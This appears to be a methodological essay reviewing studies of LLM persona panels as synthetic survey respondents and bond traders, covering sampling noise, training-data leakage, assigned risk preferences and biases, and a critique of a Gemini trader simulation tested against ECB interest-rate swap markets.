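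The formula is easy to misapply because averages of only a few answers still contain noise, which increases the variance between personas' averages. With three answers per persona, the averages in the example would have a variance of 0.01 + 0.09 / 3 = 0.04, four times the true figure. The researcher has to subtract within / R to recover "between". Collodel applies the formula to differences between press conferences rather than personas and omits this subtraction, so the reported reliabilities are somewhat too high.

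Models differ a lot in how noisy their answers are. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) collected five answers per persona and found an intraclass correlation of 0.84 for Gemini but 0.34 for EXAONE, a Korean model, which means about two-thirds of the variance in EXAONE's answers was noise. The noise averaged out over thousands of personas, but the results were still quite inaccurate. Three complete runs of the EXAONE panel had almost the same average error against the human survey, at nearly 14 percentage points.

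A panel with little noise can still be unrealistic. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Gemini's answers had 87% of the human variance, but the 31 facts in the persona accounted for 62 of those 87 points, compared with 19 out of 100 among people. Personas with different descriptions differed too much and personas with similar descriptions too little, and these errors partly cancelled out in the total. Asking again doesn't supply the missing variation, since for GPT-5-mini the variance between repeated answers was only 12% of the human variance that the facts left unexplained.

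### Removing the persona

Sampling noise is one reason to run a control, in which the model answers the same question without a persona, the same number of times and at the same settings. In the example, the control answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and adding the personas would raise it only to 0.32. The control also shows whether the model's default answer was already close to the human average.

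Park and colleagues ran a version of this control in which the model had no information about the person. Their demographic simulations matched this generic respondent's answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. When the prompt included interviews and survey answers, the simulations matched the generic respondent 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. Using US survey data, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* that personas brought no clear overall improvement and often made the match with human answers significantly worse. Most questions changed little, and most of the decline was in a few questions and under-represented groups. Without this control, researchers could credit personas with accuracy that the model would have had anyway.

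### Testing for leakage

A panel may also look realistic because the model's training data included the human answers or the events people were forecasting. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When the prompt told it to ignore everything after the bill's date, it still completed 330. For 10,000 financial headlines, the same kind of instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. Such instructions therefore do not reliably prevent a model from using what it saw in training. Finding no exact completions doesn't rule out the problem either, because a model may have learned from a text it cannot reproduce.

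They also report that GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence because only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time.

Using material from after the model's training cutoff is safer. Collodel reran the trader panel on press conferences held after that date, but there were only ten. Another option is to use confidential answers. Graham and colleagues predicted unpublished individual survey responses, which the model couldn't have memorised. It could still have learned how average optimism moved from the survey's published quarterly reports, or learned how the economy fared afterwards. To check for this, they looked at the survey from early 2020, with an information cutoff of 14 February, and found no drop in the model's optimism ahead of the pandemic. This is reassuring, but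 it covers only one quarter, and they say they cannot rule out indirect contamination.

Only one of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects tested the model on new scenarios, according to a review cited in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026).

### What should count as validation?

Researchers often show that a model matches people on some questions, then treat its answers to related questions as if people had given them. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate". The evidence for a match ranges from correlated effect sizes to judges being unable to tell simulated answers from real ones. The judges' results are particularly weak evidence about disagreement, because a hundred answers can each be convincing and still be far too alike.

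Ludwig and colleagues argue that even an accurate model can give the wrong result. To measure how well a model predicts something, they mainly require that the test data did not leak into its training. To estimate a relationship, such as how caution affects forecasts, they also require that the model's errors be unrelated to the variables in question.

Suppose cautious people forecast inflation 0.1 points higher than bold people. If a model's forecasts are 0.1 points too high for cautious personas and 0.1 points too low for bold ones, these small errors average out to zero, but the panel will show a gap of 0.3 points, three times the true size. In a regression, the estimated slope equals the true slope plus the slope of the errors. Similarly, if personas understate disagreement mainly in crises, the panel will understate how much crises divide people, even if it ranks the quarters correctly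 by level of disagreement.

Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model can safely replace human measurement for every question and population only if it reproduces that measurement exactly. A single study can tolerate errors that cancel out in the quantity it estimates, but without human answers, a researcher has no good way of knowing whether they do. Ludwig and colleagues recommend collecting a small human sample and using it to correct the simulated results, so that personas add precision to a human study but don't replace it.

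Hullman and colleagues accept this standard for testing hypotheses but, like Horton and colleagues, think simulations can be used more loosely in piloting. A researcher might simulate twenty versions of an experiment, pick the most promising and run only that one with people. The evidence then comes from the human study, so a bad simulation wastes money rather than producing a false finding.

Even a simulated pilot is useful only if the simulation is better than guesswork. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues in which models reproduced up to 81% of published main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human studies had found none. Suppose 10 of 100 hypotheses are true. At those rates, about 8 true and 75 false hypotheses would pass a simulated pilot, and one that passed would have about a 10% chance of being true, the same as before the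 pilot. The usual case is probably better, because those are the highest rates reported and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Large effects are also easier to reproduce. In another set of experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, simulations got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two failures were among the smaller ones. They suggest that laboratories publish their simulated rankings alongside the eventual human results, which would show how useful simulated pilots are in each field.

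## Controlled tests of assigned risk preferences and biases

The simplest way to test an assigned trait is to ask a model the same question with and without the trait and measure how much the answer changes. The size of the change matters as much as its direction. If the instruction "you dislike risk" changes nothing, the cautious and bold personas will agree. If it makes every cautious persona refuse every gamble, the panel will consist of a few stereotypes. A model can also get the average strength of a trait right but apply it much more consistently than a person would.

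### Models without an assigned trait

A prompt adds a trait to the tendencies a model already has. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured those tendencies in twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dating from 2022 to 2024. The scores are now out of date, but the difference they found between the models' preferences and beliefs is still useful.

The researchers used 16 questions that psychologists had designed to expose human biases, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000,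 yet most people take the safe option in the first part and the gamble in the second.

Bini and colleagues called an answer rational if it followed expected utility theory and the laws of probability, and human-like if it matched the most common human departure from them. They asked each model each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows the number of questions on which most of a model's answers were of the given kind.

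| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

These four models were 41 percentage points more likely than older models of similar size to answer a belief question rationally, and 27 points more likely to give the human-like answer to a preference question. Bini and colleagues suspect that more data and computing power made the belief answers more rational, while training on human feedback made the preference answers more human-like.

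They report a similar pattern when comparing large models with small ones, though the increase in human-like preferences was not statistically significant. I would put less weight on this comparison even if it had been significant.

The study treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. GPT-4o also scored higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of general knowledge.

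Differences between developers were also large. Google's models were 23 points less likely than OpenAI's to answer preference questions rationally, and Meta's were 25 points less likely to answer belief questions rationally. On the anchoring question, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were never anchored, while Llama 3 70B always was. A researcher who assigned anchoring to half of a Llama panel might see no difference between the halves, because the unassigned half would be anchored too.

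The most important result for studying disagreement is that the models' answers rarely varied. In 52 of the 64 combinations of model and question, all 100 answers fell into the same category. All four models gave the "human-like" answer to the ambiguity aversion question every time. But "human-like" here means the most common human answer, so a model that always gives it doesn't reproduce the answers of people who responded differently.

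### Forecasts, investments and corrective prompts

Bini and colleagues also ran two tasks closer to finance on the six models that could read charts. In the first, each model saw a plot of 40 values from a random series and forecast the next two. It then saw one more value and forecast again, for five rounds. The series differed in persistence, the fraction of a deviation from the average that carries over to the next period. If the average is 0, the latest value is 50 and persistence is 0.2, the best forecast for the next value is 10. Someone who believes persistence is 0.6 will forecast 30.

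People tend to overestimate persistence, especially when it is low. The smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did the same, while the larger models' estimates were close to the true value. But the larger models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five periods ahead or when the prompt told them what kind of process produced the series. That information makes no difference to people's forecasts. So whether a model's forecasts look rational or human can depend on the forecast horizon and on whether the prompt describes the process.

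In the investment task, each model saw price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of an endowment to invest in each. People invest more when the most eye-catching stretches of a chart show high returns. Bini and colleagues conclude that the larger models were more human-like because their investments depended more on the returns in those stretches. This holds relative to the smaller models, which tended to invest less when those returns were higher. But the study's estimates add up to a slightly negative relationship for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a positive one only for Claude 3 Opus.

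The researchers then tried to change the answers with a one-sentence persona, but the shifts were small. Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. Telling them to think of themselves as real-world retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no detectable effect on belief questions.

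A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility worked no better than the single sentence. In another prompt, the researchers added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human biases and told the models to avoid these mistakes. Rational answers fell by 29 points on the three questions tested, and human-like answers rose by about 20. Describing a bias can apparently push a model towards it even when the model is told to resist it. This is a problem for anyone correcting biases and possibly useful to someone assigning them, but it also means that an instruction's wording is a poor guide to its effect.

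Bini and colleagues think the personas worked partly by changing how the models reasoned. Models with the rational-investor prompt described their reasoning as analytical 11 points more often, and adjusting for this and for stated confidence removed almost all of the prompt's effect on preferences. This explanation is weaker because the models stated their choice before labelling their reasoning, so the label may only describe the choice, not the reasoning that led to it.

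### Telling a model to be cautious or bold

An instruction that names the risk attitude directly has much larger effects. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open models a 13-item questionnaire from personal finance. One item offers a game-show contestant $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. These choices score one to four points, in that order, and total scores run from 13 to 47. They wrote five versions each of a neutral, a cautious and an aggressive prompt, and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

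| Model | Cautious | Neutral | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |

"Instruct" marks models whose developers trained them further to follow instructions. This training nearly tripled the gap between the cautious and aggressive Llama personas, from about 10 points to 27. It also pushed the personas to the ends of the scale. The cautious Llama scored 14.7, less than two points above the minimum, so it must have picked the safest option on nearly every question.

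The study has no human respondents, so it cannot show how cautious self-described cautious people would be on the same items. But people who are cautious in one task are often not cautious in the next, so a population that almost always chose the safest option would be unusual. A panel of half cautious and half aggressive personas might well have a large enough spread, but its answers would form two clusters with few in between.

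Wang and colleagues describe the models as risk-neutral under the neutral prompt, but they measured an average score on a scale designed for people. A contestant who was risk-neutral in the economic sense would take the 5% chance of $100,000, which is worth $5,000 on average, and would score four.

### Traits the model has to infer

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) had models infer a persona's attitude to risk from a biography of about 125 words, which did not have to mention risk. One biography describes Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who hikes in the desert and is interested in day trading. A larger model wrote 400 personas, half men and half women, spread evenly across four age groups from 20 to 60. The researchers tested Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with randomness switched off.

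Liu and colleagues began by asking each model to classify every persona as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Llama classified 94.5% of the female personas as risk-averse, compared with 24.5% of the male ones, and OLMo classified 90% and 16%. Both models also classified older personas as risk-averse more often than younger ones. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because other research has found that women and older people are more risk-averse on average.

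The direction of the sex difference may be right, but its size looks exaggerated. From these percentages, sex alone accounts for about 51% of the variation in whether Llama called a persona risk-averse, and 55% for OLMo. Demographics explained very little of the lasting differences in beliefs among Vanguard's clients. This is only a loose comparison, because beliefs are not risk attitudes, but it is hard to imagine a human survey in which sex explained half the variation in attitudes to risk.

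Next, the models answered as the personas and divided $10 between a US stock fund and a government bond, given past returns and their volatility. Llama's male personas put $6.33 into stocks and its female personas $5.11. For OLMo, the amounts were $7.13 and $6.50. The sexes still differed, but far less than in the classifications. Economic conditions mattered more than sex. Llama's male personas put $6.76 into stocks when the past returns came from normal times, but only $4.43 when they came from recessions.

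The last task used prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gambles. It values a gain or loss x as

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The exponents α and β control how quickly the value changes as the amount grows. A λ above 1 makes a loss count for more than an equal gain, at least when the exponents are similar. A separate formula adjusts the probabilities, because people tend to give small chances too much weight. To estimate these numbers, Liu and colleagues offered each persona a gamble, such as a 30% chance of $200 and a 70% chance of $100, alongside seven certain amounts between $100 and $200. The amount at which the persona switched from the certain money to the gamble showed how much it valued the gamble.

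Here the differences between men and women nearly disappeared. Llama's average α was 1.2179 for men and 1.2193 for women, and OLMo's averages were 1.0052 and 1.0051. The paper's method makes these numbers look closer than they should because it fits the formula's output directly to a dollar amount, which keeps α near 1 whatever the persona does. Ignoring the adjustment to probabilities, a persona that valued the gamble above at $112 would have an α of about 0.97, and one that valued it at $159 would have an α of about 1.04. Even allowing for this, the gap between Llama's men and women is worth only about a dollar.

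The same biographies produced a stereotype in the first task, a moderate difference in the second and almost no difference in the third. Liu and colleagues attribute the last result to the task's complexity, which is plausible because both models are small. But the wording also changed, because the first task asked about the persona in the third person and the other two told the model to be that person. Running all three tasks with both wordings on a current model could separate these explanations.

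*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, 2025) also approaches risk indirectly, through personality. What a given personality implies about risk then depends on the model, so the same problem could arise.

None of these tests of assigned or inferred risk attitudes included a forecast by the personas, so they cannot show whether a cautious persona also becomes pessimistic. In standard theory, caution gives it no reason to.

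### Does caution carry over to other tasks?

A trait is more useful if it affects decisions that the researcher did not test. The best current evidence on this comes from models without assigned personas. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) studied 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, along with 547 people.

Everyone answered a survey about how likely they would be to do things like take a skydiving class or voice an unpopular opinion at work. They also chose between gambles and guaranteed amounts of money. The last part used real dilemmas, many of them written by participants, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career. One group of people rated a risky and a safe piece of advice about their own dilemmas, and another group wrote advice for others. The models did both. Another model then judged which answer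 in each pair of written answers was riskier.

The researchers dropped models that could not handle the tasks or answered too erratically, which left 29. Of these, the models that described themselves in a survey as more willing to take risks also gave and preferred riskier advice, but the models' choices between gambles did not predict either. Results for humans were similar for the advice they preferred, but neither the survey nor the gambles predicted the advice they wrote.

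This resembles the pattern in humans, whose self-reports barely match their lottery choices. It also suggests that a lottery is a poor way to check whether a persona prompt has worked. A researcher who confirms that a cautious persona turns down gambles may still learn little about whether it would leave a secure job.

The models were more consistent than people, though, and the survey predicted their behaviour more strongly. It predicted the models' advice better when they reasoned for longer, and no longer predicted it at the lowest reasoning setting. More capable models also tended to have more coherent risk preferences. Part of this consistency may come from the researchers dropping erratic models, but they excluded many human participants too. If the trend continues, newer models will be easier to characterise, but it will be harder to make them reproduce the inconsistency of human choices.

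The 29 models varied less than the people did and were slightly more risk-averse. Models from the same developer tended to have similar scores. Using a different model for each persona is therefore unlikely to produce the full human range of risk attitudes by itself.

Fish and colleagues checked whether the models were simply adapting to the person asking. In 44,196 responses, a model whose survey score was one point higher on the seven-point scale was 5.1 percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option. When the person who wrote the dilemma scored one point higher, the increase was 3.2 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The two estimates are about equally imprecise, so the writer may still have some influence. The result does suggest that a person's own writing is not a strong signal of their risk attitude to a model giving advice. A model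 told to answer as the writer might infer more from the text.

Five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, roughly fitted the relationship that the researchers had estimated from the original 29. This is encouraging for the survey as a quick test. But the differences between these models come from training, and a sentence added to one model's prompt may not affect its behavior across tasks in the same way.

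### The right preference, too consistently applied

Economists have a standard way to separate what someone prefers from how reliably they act on it. Wang and colleagues use it to study models' choices between a risky option and a safe one. If U is the expected utility of an option, the probability of choosing the risky one is

P(risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U_risky − U_safe))).

When this β is high, the person almost always picks the option with the higher utility, and when it is zero, they choose at random. It is unrelated to the β in prospect theory.

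Suppose people value money at its square root, which makes them risk-averse, and must choose between a 50% chance of $100 and a certain $30. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, and the certain money has a utility of √30, or about 5.48. About 38% of them choose the gamble when β = 1 and fewer than 1% when β = 10, so people with the same risk preference can disagree substantially or hardly at all, depending on β.

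People's choices in behavioural tasks are inconsistent. A persona that makes the same choice every time lacks this inconsistency, even if its risk preference is correct. A study that checks only the average risk preference of its personas would miss the difference.

Wang and colleagues fitted many utility formulas to the choices of their six models. The best formula predicted 94% of new choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 60% for a small DeepSeek model trained to reason. The models had all looked much alike on the questionnaire. A low figure could mean that a model chooses inconsistently, as people do, or that it follows a rule none of the formulas describe. Asking the same question repeatedly would help to tell these apart.

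### Setting a trait to a chosen strength

A prompt such as "You are cautious" does not specify how cautious the model should be. Wang and colleagues found that prompts could push a model in the right direction but not to a chosen level, and that including examples of choices in the prompt had unstable effects. The best method was further training, for which they picked a utility formula, used it to choose between thousands of randomly generated options, and trained the model to make the same choices.

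Training a model on example choices comes closest to programming a risk preference, but it has practical drawbacks. The researcher needs access to the model's training, which rules out many commercial models, and personas with different preferences may each need a separately trained version. The example choices must also include some human inconsistency. If they always favour the option with the higher utility, the model will learn perfect consistency along with the preference.

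Liu and colleagues trained their models differently. They paired each persona with one statement that fitted its risk attitude and one that did not, and trained the models to prefer the first. For example, a risk-loving persona should find placing risky bets thrilling. They then tested the models on gambles, using new personas whose biographies made their risk attitudes clear, such as an entrepreneur who skydives and buys cryptocurrencies, or an accountant who avoids speculative investments.

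Training substantially changed Llama's results for losses. With the untrained model's average estimates, the formula above gives a $100 loss a value of about −80 for personas who were bold about both gains and losses, and −78 for those who were cautious about both. The two values were nearly the same even though the biographies spelled out the difference between the personas. After training, the values were −47 and −97.

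Liu and colleagues report that training moved OLMo's λ and β in the intended directions, but the two changes nearly cancel out. The trained OLMo values a $100 loss at about −101 for both bold and cautious personas. Neither model's α changed much. The published version, by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), adds a measure called the Risk Disparity Score and tests putting examples in the prompt as well as training. Its narrower conclusion is that training can improve the parameters related to losses.

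The researchers labelled each persona in the training data with the same method as in their first task, in which the models had called at least 90% of women risk-averse. Training on these labels could teach a model to act on a stereotype that it had previously only stated.

Other biases need a similar check on their strength. In Yee and Sharma's formula for anchoring, a persona with an α of 0.5 should move its answer by half a point when the anchor moves by one point. A researcher can test this by giving the same persona anchors of 2% and 4%. If its answers are 2.9% and 3.1%, they moved only a tenth as far as the anchor, so α is 0.9. The study should use this measured value, even if the prompt tells the persona to anchor strongly.

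## Synthetic traders tested against interest-rate markets

Collodel, an economist at the Central Bank of Malta, tested whether a panel of biased personas disagrees when real people would. Changing one trait at a time shows whether a model responds to that trait, but it can't answer this question. Collodel had a model simulate 30 traders reacting to European Central Bank (ECB) press conferences. If the simulated traders disagree most about the conferences that unsettle real markets, a central bank could try out a statement on them before publishing it.

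### Press conferences and interest-rate swaps

The ECB sets interest rates for the euro area. After each monetary policy meeting, its president reads a statement and takes questions from journalists. Investors listen for hints about future rates, and the prices of interest-rate contracts can move while the president is still speaking.

One of these contracts is the overnight index swap. One side pays a fixed interest rate for an agreed period, and the other pays the average overnight rate over that period. The overnight rate is the interest rate on loans repaid the next day. If investors expect this rate to average 2.5% over the next two years, the fixed rate on a two-year swap will be close to 2.5%, apart from a premium for risk. Collodel prefers swaps to government bonds because bond yields also include compensation for the risk that a government won't repay.

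The human benchmark is the range between the highest and lowest swap rates on the day after the conference. If the two-year rate moves between 2.40% and 2.52%, the range is 0.12 percentage points, or 12 basis points. The study uses swaps lasting three months, two years and ten years.

### Thirty traders in one response

The sample covers 293 conferences from June 1998 to March 2026. For each one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received the transcript and a description of a market with 30 traders. Each trader was to have high, medium or low risk aversion, one or two biases such as anchoring or herding (following the crowd), and a style of interpretation, such as "Skeptic" or "Narrative-Driven". The model then forecast all three swap rates for each trader. Collodel calculated the standard deviation of the 30 forecasts at each maturity and averaged it over ten runs at temperature 1.

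The prompt lists the possible traits and leaves Gemini to assign them to 30 new traders, which it makes up for every conference and every run. Gemini returns a table of each trader's number, forecasts and confidence, but not their traits. So there is no way to check whether traders given an anchoring bias showed it, or whether cautious traders forecast lower rates than bold ones.

Gemini also generates all 90 forecasts in a single response. When it reaches trader 20, the first 19 traders' forecasts are already in its context, so it can widen or narrow the spread as it goes. People surveyed separately can't adjust their answers to each other's. Each response is therefore closer to one estimate of how divided a market would be than to 30 opinions, and ten runs supply ten observations per conference rather than 300.

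The prompt also includes an instruction to "reflect diversity in interpretation, risk tolerance, and horizon." This may be why the traders disagree widely, while some other panels of forecaster personas show almost no spread. But Gemini received the same instruction for every conference, so it alone can't explain why the traders disagreed more about some conferences than others.

### How closely the spread follows the market

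The simulated spread was narrow when policy was predictable. While the ECB held rates near zero and gave clear guidance, the spread was below 5 basis points for three-month rates and around 10 to 15 for longer rates. The spread for longer rates rose above 40 basis points in the 2008–09 financial crisis and reached about 60 in 2022–23, when the ECB was raising rates quickly.

The table gives the rank correlation between the market's range and several measures taken from the transcripts.

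| Measure | 3 months | 2 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of simulated traders | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Reading difficulty | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Number of words | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Hedging words ("may", "could") | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Uncertainty words ("risk", "volatility") | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Balance of words favouring higher or lower rates | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Collodel suggests that the correlation is highest for the two-year rate because that rate depends mostly on what the ECB will do next, the subject of the press conference. Ten-year rates also depend on long-run growth and inflation, and three-month rates often barely move. The two-year correlation of 0.53 means that the traders' ranking of the conferences accounts for about 28% (0.53²) of the variation in the market's ranking.

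The simulated traders clearly beat the five text measures, but those are weak baselines. Each counts one surface feature of the transcript, and none uses the date. Gemini had the date and was trained on a great deal of text about the autumn of 2008. A stronger baseline would have been to ask Gemini to rate each transcript's ambiguity from 1 to 10 without simulating any traders.

The long sample also makes the task easier. Calm and turbulent periods in the euro market have each lasted for years, so a measure that only separated crisis years from quiet ones would have a respectable correlation. It would be of little use for predicting whether next month's conference will cause more disagreement than the last one.

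### Past volatility

Volatile markets tend to stay volatile regardless of what the ECB president says. Collodel therefore ran a regression that predicts the range after each conference from the average range over the three days before it. Prior volatility alone explained 24.8% of the variation, and adding the simulated spread raised this to 37.9%. With prior volatility held constant, the range was about 3 basis points wider for each additional 10 basis points of simulated spread.

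This is the best evidence that the simulation adds something to the market data traders can already see. The regression pools the three maturities, and longer rates move more than three-month rates at most conferences, so some of the gain could come from Gemini's output reflecting that pattern. Probably little of it does, because the coefficient on the spread hardly changed when the regression allowed for a different average range at each maturity. R² then rose to 0.403, but the study doesn't report R² for prior volatility and maturity alone, so the simulated traders' exact contribution is unclear.

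In another test, on 90 conferences, the prompt included the market's ranges before and after the three previous meetings. Gemini's spreads put the conferences in much the same order with or without these figures (the rank correlation was above 0.7 at every maturity), and neither version followed the market significantly better than the other.

The extra figures did change the size of the spread. At ten years, the original spread exceeded the market's range by an average of 6.2 basis points, and the new one by only 0.7. Collodel concludes that the original prompt is good enough for ranking conferences and that the longer one is better for estimating levels. At two years, however, the average error barely improved, going from 2.0 basis points too high to 1.8 too low. The typical miss in either direction still shrank by about a fifth.

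Calling the original spread too high is also odd, because a standard deviation across 30 forecasts and a price range over one day are different quantities that need not be equal. (If 30 forecasts follow a bell curve, the distance from the lowest to the highest is about four times their standard deviation.) The longer prompt describes the market ranges to Gemini as standard deviations, so Gemini could have improved its levels just by giving its traders similar numbers. The study tests whether the spread widens at the right times, but because the two quantities differ, it can't show whether the spread is the right size or provide a disagreement ratio.

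### Conferences the model could not have read about

Gemini 2.5 Flash's training data ends in January 2025. For earlier conferences, that data may include the transcript, the next day's market reports and years of later commentary. The prompt includes an instruction to use only what was known on the conference date, but Ludwig and colleagues found such instructions unreliable in their own tests.

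The correlation was 0.43 across the ten conferences held after the cutoff. That is encouraging, but the figure comes from 30 observations, three from each conference, and the three are not independent. If all 30 were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. With ten independent observations, the interval would include zero.

Pooling the maturities inflates this correlation more than it inflates the regression result. If Gemini had given the same three spreads at every conference, narrow for three-month rates and wide for ten-year rates, the pooled correlation would still be positive, because market ranges are usually wider at longer maturities too. Calculating the correlation separately for each maturity would remove this effect, but with ten conferences the estimates would be very imprecise.

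The largest miss came in March 2026, when the market swung far more than the traders disagreed. Collodel attributes this to a sudden escalation of conflict in the Middle East and argues that the simulation captures uncertainty created by the ECB's words but not by outside events. That explanation is sensible for one miss, but it would be more convincing as a general rule if someone had listed the outside events for all 293 conferences before looking at the errors.

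### Different runs, wordings and models

A single run is very noisy, scoring between 0.1 and 0.5 on the 0-to-1 reliability scale, depending on the maturity. An average of ten runs scores about 0.75. Subtracting the leftover noise, as explained earlier, would lower the ten-run score to about 0.67, which is still usable. The remaining noise makes the correlations with the market somewhat lower than they would be with unlimited runs.

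Collodel also tested 15 rewordings of the prompt on a sample of 30 conferences. Some changes were trivial, such as replacing "press conference" with "policy meeting", and others described the traders differently. Reliability across wordings was 0.66 at three months, 0.60 at two years and 0.55 at ten years. Collodel ran each wording only once, so these figures also include sampling noise and probably understate how stable the measure is.

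Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small OpenAI model agreed less well with one another, with reliabilities of 0.50, 0.47 and 0.41 at the three maturities. Each model's correlation with the market was around 0.5, and the average of their spreads did better than any one of them. Averaging helps even when models differ only through error, because independent errors partly cancel, which is why the study averages ten runs. Collodel argues that it would not help in that case, and so takes the improvement as a sign that each model picks up something different about the text, which may well be true but doesn't follow from this result.

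### What do the traits contribute?

None of these checks removes the traits. All 15 rewordings and the tests with other models keep the risk profiles, biases and interpretive styles in some form. Without a panel of 30 traders with no assigned traits, nobody can say how much of the correlation, if any, comes from the traits.

The study includes the fixed-panel check mentioned earlier, which stops Gemini from making up more extreme traders in response to a confusing transcript. Collodel split the task into two prompts for 30 conferences, ten each from periods of low, medium and high volatility. Gemini first built a panel from the date and the general economic conditions. Collodel then gave it that fixed panel and the transcript and asked for the forecasts.

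The fixed panels ranked the conferences much as the original panels had, with correlations of 0.82 at three months, 0.75 at two years and 0.53 at ten years. They also appeared to follow the market about as well as the original panels, but the sample was small. At ten years, only 17 conferences had usable data, and the difference between the two designs could plausibly be more than 0.4 in either direction.

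Fixing the panel of traders prevents Gemini from tailoring them to the transcript, but not from tailoring their forecasts. Gemini still wrote all the forecasts in one response with the transcript in view, so it could have spread the numbers more widely for an ambiguous text, whoever the traders were. Contrary to Collodel's argument, the spread among fixed traders therefore need not come from their different readings of the same text.

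Gemini also built a new panel of traders for each conference, with more hedge funds when the ECB was raising rates and fewer when rates were near zero. It may have been able to infer from the date alone that a period was turbulent. A stricter test would use the same 30 traders for all 30 conferences.

Unlike the original traders, the fixed traders each received a prior view, either "Hawkish" (leaning towards higher rates), "Neutral" (leaning neither way) or "Dovish" (leaning towards lower rates). Different priors are a well-documented source of human disagreement, so this makes the panel more realistic. But the prompts also required Gemini to include a mix of prior views and not to have all the traders forecast the same direction or the same rate, so some disagreement was guaranteed regardless of what was in the transcript.

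The high correlations between the two designs may also mean that the ranking of conferences depends mostly on the transcript and the date, and little on who the traders are. The fixed traders had prior views, time horizons and types of employer, while the original traders had interpretive styles, yet both designs produced nearly the same ranking.

### Rewriting the prompt

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Collodel used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge. It was given the prompt and information on how well the resulting spread matched the market, and it rewrote the prompt to improve the match. Collodel used the first three-quarters of the conferences for this process and the last quarter as a test.

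| Prompt | Main instruction | Training conferences | Test conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulate 30 traders with the assigned traits | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | Same traits, but match the spread to the text's ambiguity | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 3 | Grade the ambiguity, then aim for a set spread | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 4 | Analyse the text, then give 30 plausible interpretations | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 5 | Score clarity, surprise and conviction, then give 30 draws | 0.36 | 0.35 |

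The second prompt was the best on both sets, so the gain didn't come from picking the winner after seeing the test scores. But nearly all the test conferences took place before Gemini's training cutoff, so memorised history could have helped every prompt in the table.

The judge improved the prompt by telling the model that disagreement among the traders "must directly reflect the level of ambiguity, surprise, or conflicting signals" in the transcript. The fixed panel was supposed to rule this out. The instruction is fine if the aim is only to predict volatility, and 0.57 is better than 0.47. But it is a problem for showing that people with different biases read the same words differently, because the model did better when told how much its traders should disagree.

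The fourth prompt comes closest in the study to a panel without traits. Collodel's summary of it mentions 30 plausible interpretations but no risk aversion, biases or styles, and the prompt performed almost exactly as well as the original. This result gives no sign that the traits are essential, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The summary is brief, and the full prompt may have kept some description of the traders. The prompt also asked for a closer analysis of the text, which could have made up for any benefit lost with the traits.

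The third prompt set explicit targets, asking for a spread of 1 to 3 basis points for clear statements and 8 to 15 or more for ambiguous ones. Its correlation was well below the original prompt's. Collodel thinks such rules restrict the model's interpretation too much. Another possible reason is that sorting conferences into three grades discards most of the information needed to rank them.

A proper ablation would take little compute. It would run the same transcripts through the same model, again asking for one table, but with 30 traders identified only by number. Two further runs would help explain the result: one with the date but no transcript, and one that queries each member of a fixed panel separately. If the traders without traits also had a correlation of about 0.5, then the biases and risk preferences would be unnecessary, at least for predicting when markets become volatile.

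### Trying out a draft

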